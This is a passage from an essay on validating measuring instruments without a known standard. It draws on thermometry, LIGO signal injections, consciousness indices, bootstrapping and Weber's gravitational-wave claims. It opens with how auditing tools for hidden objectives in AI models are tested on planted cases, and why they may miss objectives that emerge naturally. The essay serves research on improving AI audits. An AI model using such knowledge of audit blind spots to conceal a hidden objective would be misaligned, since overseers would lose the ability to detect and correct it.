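Suppose an auditing tool detects 90% of planted objectives and falsely reports a hidden objective in 5% of normal models, and a developer gives a new model a 10% chance of having a hidden objective. If the tool detects natural hidden objectives as well as planted ones, a clean report lowers that chance to about 1.2%. But if only half of natural hidden objectives resemble the planted ones, and the tool detects just 20% of the rest, its real detection rate is 55%, and a clean report lowers the chance only to 5%. The lower detection rate matters much less for a positive report, which would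 raise the chance to 55% instead of 67%.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), by Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues, gives direct evidence that planted cases can be too easy. The researchers compared models' activations before and after extra training on one narrow subject, which many models with planted behaviours have also received. Even on the first few words of unrelated texts, the difference was often enough to reveal the subject. A tool could therefore succeed just by detecting that narrow training had taken place, which would be of little use against a behaviour that emerged gradually from ordinary training. When the researchers mixed ordinary text into the narrow training, the traces became much weaker.

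Investigators can make planted cases more realistic by changing as little of the real situation as possible. LIGO's secret signals moved real mirrors, so they passed through the same noise and data processing as a real wave would. Tau and Whelan (2025), in *Investigating Hardware Injections in LIGO O3 Data*, call such signals an important check on a search method for this reason. They looked for two long-lasting signals that imitated a spinning neutron star, without restricting the search to the correct values. To verify one of them, they had to search more deeply at the exact values its makers used. A search that deep across the whole plausible range would have taken too much computing. Counting this as a success for the ordinary search would overstate its detection rate, because nobody can look up the values for a real star.

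It also helps to vary how behaviours are planted. If a tool finds a behaviour that came from documents, the next test should use one that came from conversations, or from rewards that accidentally encouraged it. Makers should plant weak examples as well as strong ones to learn where the tool stops working. They can also reserve one method of planting for the final test, since a tool adjusted on every available method may work only on those methods. Natural cases may still fall outside the range tested, but a tool whose success rate barely changes across very different methods is more likely to work on them than a tool that succeeds with only one.

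Keeping the answer secret prevents people from interpreting a vague reading to fit it. Some targets should be blanks, as the LIGO team's arrangement allowed, because investigators who know that every model has a secret will keep looking until they find one. Whoever uses the data later should also have a complete record of the targets. Fong and colleagues briefly thought they had made a discovery, but the signal was a forgotten LIGO test signal from 2007.

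Finally, someone other than the tool's makers should choose the targets. People who build a tool tend to think of the cases it was built for, even when they are trying to be fair. The academicians in Florence, who had invented neither theory of Saturn, built models of both. For neural networks, one group could plant behaviours and another could look for them, with the first group free to choose any behaviours it thought the second group's tools would miss.

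## When no target can be made: building a standard from the instruments themselves

A planted target works only if its makers can know its true state without using the instrument they are testing. The academicians in Florence could check their model of Saturn with a ruler. But nobody in 1700 could prepare a jar of water at exactly 50 degrees to test a thermometer, because they would have needed a thermometer to know the water's temperature. People still ended up with very accurate thermometers, and how they did it matters to anyone who wants to measure something just as hard to check, such as whether an unresponsive patient is conscious.

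### Three liquids in one bath

A liquid thermometer shows how far a liquid has expanded. Its maker marks the level in freezing water as 0 and the level in boiling water as 100, then divides the distance between the marks into equal steps. This assumes that the liquid expands by the same amount for every degree. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on a book by the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang, gives readings for three liquids in the same conditions:

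| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The three thermometers agree at both ends of the scale because their makers set them to agree there. In between, they differ by up to 24 degrees. Alcohol rises 22 degrees while mercury rises its first 25, and 30 degrees while mercury rises its last 25. Alcohol or mercury may expand unevenly, but nobody could tell which without a thermometer already known to be right. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. People infer a hidden quantity X from a visible one, Y, using a law X = *f*(Y), but they can't test the law without knowing some values of X.

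In 1772 Jean-André De Luc of Geneva tried to get round this by mixing. Equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should give a mixture exactly halfway between them, which on his 80-degree scale was 40. In that mixture a mercury thermometer showed 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2, so De Luc declared for mercury. But the mixture is halfway only if water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming. In 1808 the chemist John Dalton objected that nobody had settled this. Dalton's theory of heat implied that De Luc's mixtures were hotter than he thought, and a rival theory implied that they were cooler. Measuring how much heat water needs per degree also takes a thermometer. (By modern figures, De Luc's assumption was good to about a tenth of a degree at the halfway point, but he had no way to show it.)

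### Regnault lowers the demand

The French physicist Henri Victor Regnault gave up trying to prove how any fluid expands. In work published in 1847, he tested only whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other when he varied how they were made. If the thermometers disagree, they can't all be right, because a thing has only one temperature at a time. Chang calls this test comparability, and it needs no theory of heat.

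Mercury failed it. Regnault compared mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass, all set to agree at 0 and 100:

| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass | Gap between the two glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 | 1.55 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 2.95 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 | 4.64 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

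The gaps in the last column exist whether or not the air thermometer is right. They also mean that we can't define temperature simply as whatever a mercury thermometer shows, because the definition would have to specify the type of glass too.

Regnault's air thermometers measured the pressure of air trapped in a vessel. He filled one to a pressure of 763 millimetres of mercury at freezing and another to 583. At about 340 °C, their readings differed by only 0.29 degrees.

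The comparison isn't quite fair, because Regnault varied the glass in the mercury thermometers and the density of the air in the air thermometers. But we have good reason to expect glass to matter less in an air thermometer. One degree of warming raises the pressure of trapped air by about 0.37% of its value at freezing, expands mercury by about 0.018%, and expands glass by roughly 0.0025%. The glass's expansion is therefore about a seventh of mercury's, but less than a hundredth of the effect on air. Setting the marks at 0 and 100 cancels any steady difference between two glasses and leaves only differences in how evenly they expand. An unevenness that shifts a mercury reading by 6 degrees would shift an air reading by about 0.3 degrees.

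Passing this test is necessary for a thermometer to be accurate, but not sufficient. A thousand carefully made alcohol thermometers could agree perfectly with one another while all showing 44 when mercury shows 50, as retrained autoencoders can agree when they share a bias. Two types of thermometer could also both pass but disagree with each other, which would leave no way to choose between them. This was a real possibility, since Regnault found that a thermometer filled with a sulphurous gas differed from an air thermometer by almost 3 degrees at about 320 °C. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* concludes that Regnault showed air was more consistent than its rivals, not that it was correct.

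### From the hand to the thermometer

Regnault could start from decent thermometers because people had been improving on worse ones for two centuries. Chang calls this kind of improvement epistemic iteration. "We start from where we stand", he says in The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*. Investigators begin with a rough standard that they have some reason to trust, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first.

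People first judged temperature by touch. The first instruments were thermoscopes, tubes without numbers in which a fluid rose or fell. The philosopher Matthias Michel explains in *Calibration in Consciousness Science* why people could reasonably trust them. Touch is often wrong about temperature, but nobody had reason to think it was wrong most of the time, and thermoscopes agreed with it in ordinary cases.

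People could then use the thermoscope to correct their sense of touch. Someone who holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in a lukewarm bucket, feels the water as cool with the first hand and warm with the second. The water can't be both, so touch is unreliable here. A thermoscope shows the same level on both sides of the bucket. It therefore works as well as touch where touch seems reliable, and better where touch contradicts itself.

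The next step was to find fixed points. This can be done without numbers, using an instrument that returns to the same level each time it is put in the same conditions. Freezing water met this test easily. Boiling water was harder to use, because clean water in a smooth vessel can get hotter than its usual boiling point before it bubbles. According to NYU, a little dirt or dissolved air prevents this, and Henry Cavendish advised makers to put the thermometer in the steam, which is steadier than the water.

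With two fixed points, makers could add a scale and then use the resulting thermometer to correct the fixed points themselves. For example, it can show that water boils about 1 °C lower for every 300 metres of altitude, so "boiling" is a fixed point only at a stated air pressure. A maker who knows this can mark a better thermometer. This process works without a perfect standard, as long as each standard is right often enough to build the next and each new one can give results that conflict with the old.

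### Measuring the complexity of a brain's response

Doctors usually judge whether a brain-injured patient is conscious by the patient's behaviour. Patients in a vegetative state, also called unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, open their eyes but show only reflexes. Those in a minimally conscious state sometimes act purposefully. A conscious patient who can't move or understand instructions could look just like an unconscious one, so a measure that doesn't rely on behaviour would be valuable.

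One of the best tested is the perturbational complexity index, or PCI, which Casali (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, introduced. The idea behind it is that the parts of a conscious brain influence each other but don't all do the same thing. The procedure goes like this:

1. A coil against the head sends a magnetic pulse into the surface of the brain, and 60 electrodes record the response for about 300 milliseconds. Researchers repeat this, typically more than 100 times, and average the results.
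2. Software estimates which parts of the brain's surface the signals came from. It marks each part, at each moment, as 1 if it is clearly more active than usual and 0 if it isn't, which gives a large grid of 1s and 0s.
3. A compression method related to the one in ZIP files counts how many distinct pieces it needs to rebuild the grid.
4. The software compares this count with the count for a random grid that has the same share of 1s.

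In symbols,

PCI = *c* log₂ *L* / (*L* × *H*),

where *L* is the number of cells in the grid, *c* is the number of pieces, and *H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) for a share *p* of 1s. Suppose the grid has a million cells and 10% of them are 1s. Then *H* is about 0.47, and a random grid would need about 23,500 pieces. If the real grid needs 12,900, the PCI is 0.55, a typical value for someone awake. If it needs 5,600, the PCI is 0.24, typical of deep sleep.

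The index can be low because the pulse affects only one small area, leaving most of the grid blank, or because it sets off the same slow wave everywhere, making the grid full but repetitive. Both kinds of grid compress well. Casali shows both cases in one volunteer during deep sleep. A weak pulse produced a brief local response and a strong one produced a response across much of the brain, but both gave a PCI just over 0.2. The same person scored 0.51 when awake.

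The apparatus can add its own activity to the recording. Ziemann, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, warn that the pulse disturbs the electrodes and can make scalp muscles twitch, and that the muscle signals are especially hard to remove. The coil also clicks, and the brain responds to the sound. Researchers therefore play masking noise through earphones and ignore the first few milliseconds after the pulse.

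### A cutoff from people who can talk

To turn PCI into a test, researchers needed people they knew to be conscious or unconscious. Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, used 150 people who could describe their experience, either at the time or afterwards. Some were healthy, and others had brain injuries but could communicate. The conscious conditions included dreaming and ketamine anaesthesia, in which people don't respond to the world but later report experiences. The unconscious conditions were dreamless sleep and anaesthesia with three other drugs. A cutoff of 0.31 detected every conscious case (100% sensitivity) with no false positives (100% specificity).

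Including people who were dreaming or on ketamine was a good decision. If everyone in the conscious group had been awake, the cutoff might only have separated responsive people from unresponsive ones, which doctors can already do.

Still, the 100% figure is slightly inflated, because Casarotto and colleagues chose the cutoff that best divided these same people. As with the lanterns, a perfect score on a limited number of cases also leaves room for errors. Even with unconscious recordings from 60 people, for example, the true false-positive rate could be almost 5%. The reference also depends on memory, so someone who has an experience and forgets it counts as unconscious. This is a concern with midazolam, one of the anaesthetics, which doctors often use because patients remember so little afterwards.

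Casarotto and colleagues then applied the cutoff to patients who couldn't report anything. It classed 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients (94.7%) as conscious. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues, 2020) reports a separate test in Moscow, where the same cutoff classed 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients as conscious. The people who analysed the recordings didn't know the diagnoses.

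The hard cases are the vegetative patients with high scores, 9 of 43 in the first study and 4 of 11 in Moscow. They may be conscious, or their brains may respond in a complex way without any experience. Chance errors at the benchmark rate are not a plausible explanation. Even if that rate were 5%, the probability of nine or more false positives among 43 unconscious patients would be only about 1 in 4,000. But the rate might be higher in badly injured brains, and if it were 21%, false positives could account for all nine.

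This is the Galilean strategy again, with severe brain injury as the boundary. The benchmark group offers some help, because it shows that people with injured brains can score high when they are conscious. It helps much less with false positives, because checking for those would require injured patients who are unconscious, and nobody can identify such patients with certainty. Rosanova, Fecchio and colleagues (2018), in *Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain*, trace the loss of complexity in unresponsive patients to brief silences in the cortex like those of sleep. This gives us reason to expect low scores to mean something similar in sleepers and patients, but we can infer little from it about what high scores mean in patients.

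Recovery could provide a later check, but so far there are very few cases. Six months later, Sinitsyn and colleagues had follow-up information on three of their high-scoring vegetative patients. One had become minimally conscious, and the other two had not improved. Recovery is also an imperfect check, because a patient can be conscious and never recover, or be unconscious on the day of the test and recover afterward.

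### Can anyone calibrate a measure of consciousness?

Some philosophers think this enterprise lacks a foundation. Elizabeth Irvine argues that people's reports are the only accepted way to find out what they experience, so there is nothing to check the reports against. The alternative is to model how people produce reports and correct for the errors, but Eric Schwitzgebel has called introspection "a cognitive confluence of crazy spaghetti".

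Michel answers with the example of the thermoscope. An inaccurate standard can still help calibrate another if it is right in many cases and people can tell where it goes wrong. Consciousness researchers have two rough standards. One is performance, meaning how well someone distinguishes one stimulus from another, since people who see a thing better are more likely to be conscious of it. The other is report, since people can usually tell whether they are conscious of something. The two normally agree, but they conflict in blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the visual part of the brain can point to or identify objects that they say they can't see. Michel sides with report in these cases. A procedure based on reports can therefore match performance in ordinary cases and improve on it in blindsight, just as the thermoscope matched and improved on the hand's sense of temperature.

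McKilliam (2025), in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, agrees with Michel's conclusion but thinks the bucket analogy fails. In the bucket, the same water feels warm to one hand and cool to the other, so touch alone shows that something is wrong. Blindsight patients consistently deny seeing the objects, so their reports give no internal sign of error. The reports conflict only with the patients' performance, and choosing either over the other looks arbitrary. A second worry is that people may trust performance as a standard only because they have noticed in their own case that they see best what they are conscious of. If so, it is hard to see how that standard could overrule the introspective reports it was based on.

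McKilliam proposes looking for a common cause. If touch and thermometers usually agree, the best explanation is that both respond to the same thing. When they disagree, people can ask whether an error in touch or in the thermometer would better explain everything they know. To check reports of conscious experience, researchers would look for things that accompany the reports and probably share a cause with them. McKilliam's example is mental imagery. People who say they have no mental images show a weaker fear response to frightening stories, and their pupils don't react when they imagine something bright. Imagining a pattern also has little effect on which of two competing patterns they see first. If someone claimed vivid imagery but sound experiments found the same weak or absent responses, the claim would start to look doubtful.

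The reverse case is harder, because someone who denies having images but shows all their effects may be wrong about their own mind or may have unconscious imagery. McKilliam would look for a distinct group of such people, with corresponding differences in their brains. That seems the right thing to look for, though a sceptic could reply that people in this group might still have experiences they can't report. The method works best when the disputed explanation predicts something other than the disputed fact.

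### Outward from healthy adults

Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024), in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, propose extending consciousness tests to new groups one step at a time. Researchers would first compare several tests in healthy adults, who can report their experiences. They would then take the tests that agree, try them on similar groups, such as sedated adults, patients or infants, and see whether the tests still agree. The results would change their trust in each test for both the new group and the original one. Researchers would move on to more distant animals only after these steps, and later to AI systems and neural organoids (small lab-grown clumps of brain tissue).

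When two tests disagree, researchers can use the odds rule to combine the results if they can estimate the rates. Suppose a brain scan shows that a patient is following an instruction to imagine playing tennis, but the patient shows no sign of following a story. Using invented figures, suppose 20% of conscious patients and 1% of unconscious ones would pass the tennis test, while 60% of conscious patients and 98% of unconscious ones would fail the story test. If the errors are independent, the combined likelihood ratio is 20 × 0.61, or about 12, which raises a 10% chance of consciousness to about 58%. Failing the story test has only a small effect because most conscious patients would fail it too.

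Those rates apply to a particular population, however. Bayne and colleagues point out that following commands may be good evidence of consciousness in a human patient but poor evidence in an AI system. It also isn't obvious which populations count as near. A newborn baby is closer to a human adult by ancestry than an octopus is, but the octopus might be closer in some mental abilities.

Researchers have used PCI on animals. *Thermodynamics of consciousness* (2026) describes a version that stimulates the animal's brain directly and records from inside it. An animal can't report whether it is conscious, but researchers can check whether its score falls under anaesthesia, as a person's does. This is useful for comparing states within a species that is conscious when awake, but it can't show that a species is conscious, because anaesthetics could simplify brain activity even in one that isn't.

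Tests based on learning have a similar weakness. Trace conditioning is learning to connect two events separated by a gap in time. Some researchers link it to consciousness in humans and infer that animals capable of it are conscious. Schwitzgebel's *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* says that a forthcoming paper by Michel convincingly challenges the assumptions behind this inference.

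The furthest extension so far is to machines. *Beyond the brain* (2025) proposes an index derived from human brain scans as a guide to whether robots could be conscious. One could easily calculate something like PCI for a neural network by disturbing some of its activations and compressing the response. But the cutoff of 0.31 was derived from human brains, using a particular grid of locations and a window of 300 milliseconds. Nobody knows the false-positive rate for machines, and there are no machines of known status on which to measure it. Under Bayne and colleagues' scheme, the extension to machines should come last, after the tests have survived many smaller extensions.

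### Convergence and stable error

Repeated correction can produce perfect agreement on a wrong answer. Suppose the true temperature is 50 and three thermometers show 53, 55 and 57. If their makers repeatedly adjust each one halfway towards the average, they get 54, 55 and 56, then 54.5, 55 and 55.5, and eventually 55 on all three. The thermometers now agree, but their average is still 5 degrees too high. Further rounds can't reduce this error, because the adjustments depend only on how the thermometers differ from each other.

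Thermometry had checks that could detect errors shared by all the instruments. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a concept of temperature that did not depend on any particular thermometer, and based one on the theory of heat engines. He and James Joule then measured how real gases depart from the ideal behaviour this scale requires. For air over Regnault's range, the corrections were well under a degree. They could have been much larger, in which case Regnault's thermometers would have agreed with one another but all been wrong by similar amounts.

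The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the very high temperatures of his kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. His scale put the melting point of silver at about 2,600 °C, but it is actually 962 °C. Wedgwood's critics used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool or extending the air thermometer beyond its tested range. According to NYU, Chang judges that each of these methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other. This agreement was a considerable strength because there is no particular reason to expect an error in the law of cooling to match an error in the expansion of air.

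Consciousness research has fewer checks of this kind, because most of its standards ultimately depend on reports. Michel (2017), in *Methodological Artefacts in Consciousness Science*, argues that relying on reports has already biased the search for the brain activity that goes with consciousness. A person who reports seeing something also has to notice it, remember it and prepare an answer, and researchers can mistake the brain activity behind those tasks for the activity behind the experience. If they then choose new tests for matching that activity, the tests will agree with each other and with the reports, but all of them could be measuring the ability to form a memory that someone can later describe.

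PCI avoids one version of this error, since dreamers score high while making no report. But researchers know the dreamers were dreaming only because they said so on waking. To separate experience from memory, researchers would need cases where they have an independent reason to expect one without the other. They could, for instance, wake sleepers at different delays after a high score. If reports of dreams became rarer as the delay grew, forgetting would be a good explanation for why some sleepers report nothing. If sleepers woken immediately after a high score often reported nothing, either the memories vanish at once or the index has a false-positive rate that the benchmark didn't reveal.

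Tests of consciousness may also have no single thing to measure. Very different instruments could be made to agree on temperature because it turned out to be one quantity. If "consciousness" covers several abilities that happen to occur together in healthy adults, tests that agree in those adults should disagree systematically in patients, infants and animals, even with better calibration.

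## What practical success shows: the limits of trial and error

Galileo had no theory of how to grind a good lens, so he ground many, looked through them, and kept the few that gave a sharp view. Most people come to trust an instrument by trying it and finding that it works, and usually they are right to. But this method requires something other than the instrument to show whether the attempt succeeded. That requirement is easy to overlook because it is nearly always met in everyday life.

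The sociologist Harry Collins, for example, followed a physicist named Harrison who was trying to build two lasers of a type he already knew. Franklin and Collins, in *Two Kinds of Case Study and a New Agreement* (2016), recall that Harrison had great difficulty despite his experience and excellent contacts. But he could always tell whether he had succeeded, because a working laser of this type can vaporise concrete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* adds that he eventually found errors in his apparatus and the lasers worked once he corrected them.

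On the ground, Galileo had clear feedback, since anyone could ride out to a distant palace and count its windows. In the sky, he had little beyond the few details that a sharp naked eye could confirm. Trial and error removes only the faults that feedback reveals. A lens-maker who throws away every lens that blurs distant windows will end up with lenses that are good for counting windows, but those lenses can still show stars as false discs.

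### A driver and her fuel gauge

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described what can go wrong when someone has no outside feedback but reasons as if she had it. In his example, a driver named Roxanne has never checked whether her fuel gauge works. Titelbaum sets out her reasoning in *Tell Me You Love Me*. She sees that the gauge reads "full", believes the tank is full, and concludes that the gauge is right on this occasion. The next day it reads a quarter, so she believes the tank is a quarter full and concludes that the gauge is right again. After many days she has recorded no errors, so she decides that the gauge is reliable.

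Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and hardly anyone thinks Roxanne has learned anything about her gauge. A working gauge would score ten out of ten by her method, but so would a gauge stuck at "full" or one whose needle moved at random, so the likelihood ratio of her perfect record is 1. Suppose she instead checked the gauge against a dipstick, and both had five possible readings from empty to full. A gauge whose readings were random would match the dipstick one time in five, and would match it ten times in a row only about once in ten million.

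Vogel used the story to criticize reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's gauge is reliable, so each of her steps seems justified under reliabilism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* points out that the same problem arises for any theory that lets people learn from a source before they have reason to think it reliable. But the philosopher James Van Cleve argues that forbidding such learning leads to wide-ranging scepticism, presumably because nobody could then begin to trust their own eyes.

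Titelbaum thinks the fault lies in what he calls a no-lose investigation. An investigation of a claim is no-lose if three things are true of the investigator:

- She has no justification for the claim at the start.
- She knows that she will not end up with justification for rejecting it.
- She knows that if the claim is true, she will end up with justification for accepting it.

His example is a king who wonders whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests, truthfully if he has had any and with convincing inventions if he hasn't. The jester talks all evening, and every story happens to be true. The king has no more reason to believe in the conquests than he had before, because he would have heard such stories either way. Drilling for oil is different, even when there is oil below, because the driller doesn't know in advance whether the hole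 will be dry.

This explains why people can sometimes learn about an instrument from its readings alone. Titelbaum's version of the story only works because Roxanne's brother drives the car or adds fuel before each check, so the readings follow no pattern. Without him, she could see whether the gauge falls as she drives and jumps when she buys petrol. A broken gauge would probably fail this test. Galileo's records of Jupiter were evidence for the same reason. The spots could have wandered off or moved without any regular period, but they didn't. He would have been bootstrapping if he had counted each sighting of the spots as another time the telescope had correctly shown him moons.

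People sometimes treat a tool's findings as evidence that the tool is accurate, without checking those findings independently. Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 conversations through a sparse autoencoder, and a feature labeled "deception" is active in 40 of them. If the researcher reports that the tool has caught 40 deceptions and counts this in the tool's favour, they are relying on the tool's label without separate evidence that those conversations contain deception.

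### Weber's gravitational waves

In March 1610 Galileo wrote that he had made more than sixty telescopes, and that only a few were good enough to show everything he had observed, including Jupiter's moons. Sorting telescopes this way is sensible if the moons exist, but if they don't, he was selecting telescopes with a particular defect.

Collins calls this problem the experimenter's regress. A good detector is one that gives correct results, but when nobody knows the correct result, finding it requires a good detector. His main example is the physicist Joseph Weber, who claimed to have detected gravitational waves. Weber's detectors were large aluminium bars that should ring very slightly when a wave passes. He looked for moments when two widely separated bars both rang more than usual. Franklin reports in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (Nautilus, 2017) that Weber's detections came about 1,000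 times as often as calculations from Einstein's theory predicted. Six other experiments detected no waves.

Collins argued that the six groups that disagreed with Weber did not have to conclude that he was wrong. They could have concluded that their own detectors were worse than his. In Collins's account, scientists ended the regress through negotiation, and their careers and other interests helped determine the outcome. He saw one critic's forceful campaign as the crucial step, because it encouraged everyone to treat Weber's results as flawed.

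The historian and philosopher of physics Allan Franklin replied that the scientists had good reasons, which they gave in their publications. The critics fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and detected them. Weber's preferred method of analysis missed such pulses, both when the critics tried it and when Weber did. Weber answered that real waves came in longer pulses, which his method was better at finding. So the critics analysed their own data with his method, and still found nothing. They also exchanged data and programs to check one another's work.

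Weber had also suggested that a bar might store energy that a weak wave could release, which would make it far more sensitive than the calculations implied. To test this, Ronald Drever and his colleagues spent two months feeding in pulses too small to detect, and none became detectable. They then sent in five equal pulses in quick succession. If the bar had stored energy, the first pulse should have used some of it up and come out larger than the last, but all five looked much the same.

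Collins replies to the argument from calibration that somebody can always ask whether an artificial pulse affects the bar as a gravitational wave would, so Weber could have held out longer by refusing the test. Later experimenters instead used the gravity of rotating weights close to the bar, but Weber could have refused that test as well, because the pull of a nearby weight is not a gravitational wave.

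Even a small chance that this objection is right greatly weakens the evidence against Weber's waves. Suppose each of the six detectors had a 90% chance of registering the waves, provided that real waves act like the pulses. Six independent failures would then divide the odds that the waves existed by a million. But if there is a 5% chance that real waves differ from the pulses in a way that hides them from all six detectors, the same failures divide the odds by only about 20. Adding a seventh detector would hardly help, because it would rely on the same assumption as the other six.

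But the objection defends only the possibility that gravitational waves exist. Weber's evidence for them had faults that anyone could identify without knowing whether they do. A programming error, which Weber admitted, had produced false coincidences between his detectors. He also reported coincidences between his own data and another group's when the two sets had been recorded four hours apart. No gravitational wave could have caused these, because one crosses the Earth in a fraction of a second. Weber had accidentally carried out the time-shift test that LIGO's analysts later used, and his analysis failed it.

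Trial and error may explain how this happened. Collins suggests that Weber had learned his habits on a submarine chaser in the Second World War, where a missed submarine could sink the ship but a false alarm wasted only a few depth charges. One critic, repeating a widely held view rather than an eyewitness account, told Collins that Weber would adjust his equipment until he got a signal, then try twelve ways of defining an event and twenty thresholds. If each of those 240 combinations had an independent chance of about 1 in 740 of showing an excess of three standard deviations from noise alone, the chance that at least one would do so is about 28%. The combinations overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still far above 1 in 740. At sea, Weber would have found out whether there was a submarine, but in the laboratory he could judge his choices only by whether they produced a signal.

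Weber defended himself against the charge of tuning. He had stopped taking a direct part in reducing the data in 1972, and in 1976 he published an analysis of nine days of data that showed an excess at a wide range of thresholds. This is a relevant answer, although results at different thresholds are far from independent when they come from the same nine days. Franklin finds that nobody bothered to reply. He takes this as a sign that Weber had lost all credibility on the subject, which is at least partly the social process that Collins was describing.

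The two men have since come closer to agreement. Collins denies ever saying that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication is impossible. In their joint paper they agree that the acceptance of scientific results has a social component, but still differ over method and over what particular people intended. Franklin also regards the case as unusual, because in most experiments it is clear that the calibration signal resembles the real one. That seems right, but people most need a way to validate an instrument when the resemblance is unclear.

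LIGO made the first direct detection of a gravitational wave in 2015. The wave was far too weak for Weber's bars to have registered, so the discovery did not vindicate him.

### Intuition as an uncalibrated instrument

Vogel's argument against reliabilism depends on the judgement that Roxanne isn't justified, and Titelbaum notes that writers on bootstrapping mostly just trust this intuition. Philosophers often describe an imaginary case, consult their intuition about it, and reject any theory that conflicts with that intuition. In *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, Cummins (1998) compared this practice to using an uncalibrated telescope. People could check Galileo's telescope by pointing it at a ship or a palace and then going to look, but philosophers have no comparable way to check whether intuitions about justification are accurate.

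Cummins turned this into a dilemma. To calibrate intuition, philosophers would need some other way to find out the truth about justification. If they had one, they would no longer need intuition, and without one, they have no reason to trust it.

The first half of the dilemma is weaker than the second. People can check a telescope by counting a palace's windows up close, and then use it on palaces that nobody can reach. Similarly, if they can find the truth another way in some cases, they can use those cases to calibrate intuition for others. Intuitions about probability can be checked this way, and in the Monty Hall problem they do badly. A prize is behind one of three doors, a contestant picks a door, and a host who knows where the prize is opens another door that has no prize. Most people feel that the two remaining doors are now equally likely to hide the prize, but counting the possibilities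 shows that the contestant wins two times in three by switching. People can't easily show, however, that intuitions about justification are similar enough to intuitions about probability for such checks to calibrate them.

Critics have also tested intuition in a way that doesn't require knowing the right answers. In 2008 Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg asked people whether a man in an imaginary case had knowledge or merely a true belief. The answers depended on which other case people had read first, so the intuition was evidently responding to something besides the case itself. Mercury thermometers failed the same test when Regnault changed the glass. *Intuition & Calibration* (2012) concludes from results like these that philosophers can't currently tell good intuitions from bad. It finds no good way to calibrate them yet, but allows that someone may find one.

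Other philosophers reject the demand for calibration. Ernest Sosa replied to Cummins that it would also rule out perception and memory, since nobody can check their senses as a whole without using them. Irikefe, in a 2024 article in *Synthese*, treats the argument as a form of scepticism and holds that its negative conclusion can be resisted. Being unable to rule out a distortion is indeed different from having found one. But Sosa's reply does not remove perception's advantage over intuition, which is that perceptual mistakes can have practical consequences, such as tripping after misjudging the height of a step. A philosopher can be wrong about Roxanne for an entire career without any such consequence.

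### Which successes count

Even with outside feedback, not every success is evidence of truth. In Magnus's example, the belief that smoking is harmful may help someone quit, but so might the belief that evil aliens will strike down anyone who lights up. Kitcher, who thinks success is usually a sign of truth, therefore restricts the kind that counts. In Magnus's summary, the success must be at predicting things and guiding interventions, across many applications that require fine distinctions. The tasks must be ones in which errors lead to failure, and the success must not come from errors that cancel out.

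The last condition is the hardest to check while an instrument keeps succeeding. Suppose a navigator's clock is four minutes fast. The Earth turns one degree in four minutes, so every position the navigator calculates is one degree too far west. If the chart also puts the home harbour one degree too far west, the ship arrives safely every time. After twenty safe voyages, the navigator might reasonably conclude that both the clock and the chart are accurate. But on the first voyage to a correctly charted harbour on the equator, the ship will miss it by about 111 kilometres. Sailing to different harbours would have exposed the errors, which is a good reason to require many different applications.

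Kitcher applied the Galilean strategy to this kind of success. People can often act on a theory first and check later whether it was true, as Galileo's guests could check the windows they had seen through the telescope. If the theories that succeed in these cases all turn out to be true, Kitcher thinks it is reasonable to infer truth from success in cases that nobody can check.

Magnus accepts the strategy for telescopes and microscopes, where the same physical instrument is used on familiar and unfamiliar objects, but not for theories. Successful theories share nothing comparable, so the success of a true theory about visible things is a poor guide to why another theory succeeds with invisible ones. Ian Hacking, who defended trusting what people see through microscopes, was similarly cautious about theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) explains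 his view that theories and laboratory equipment develop together until they fit each other. When the results also work outside the laboratory, Hacking does not think the theories' truth explains it.

An interpretability tool is a fixed piece of software that a researcher can run on a new text, much as one can move a microscope from a coin to a pond. But the labels it gives to features are small theories about the network. A feature's usefulness for one purpose may be a good reason to expect it to be useful for similar purposes, but a much weaker reason to believe its label.

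### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

In May 2024 Anthropic let the public talk to a version of its model Claude in which researchers had greatly amplified a feature labeled "Golden Gate Bridge". The model brought up the bridge in reply to almost anything. This was convincing evidence that the feature had something to do with the bridge. It did not establish that sparse autoencoders, the tool used to find the feature, are useful, since anyone can make a model talk about a bridge by asking it to.

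In 2025 three groups compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues studied classification, mostly with the model Gemma-2-9B. They collected 113 sets of labeled texts and, for each set, trained ordinary probes on the model's activations and other probes on a small number of autoencoder features. They expected the autoencoder to help most when data were poor, so they also tried very small or unbalanced samples, wrong labels, and test texts that differed from the training texts.

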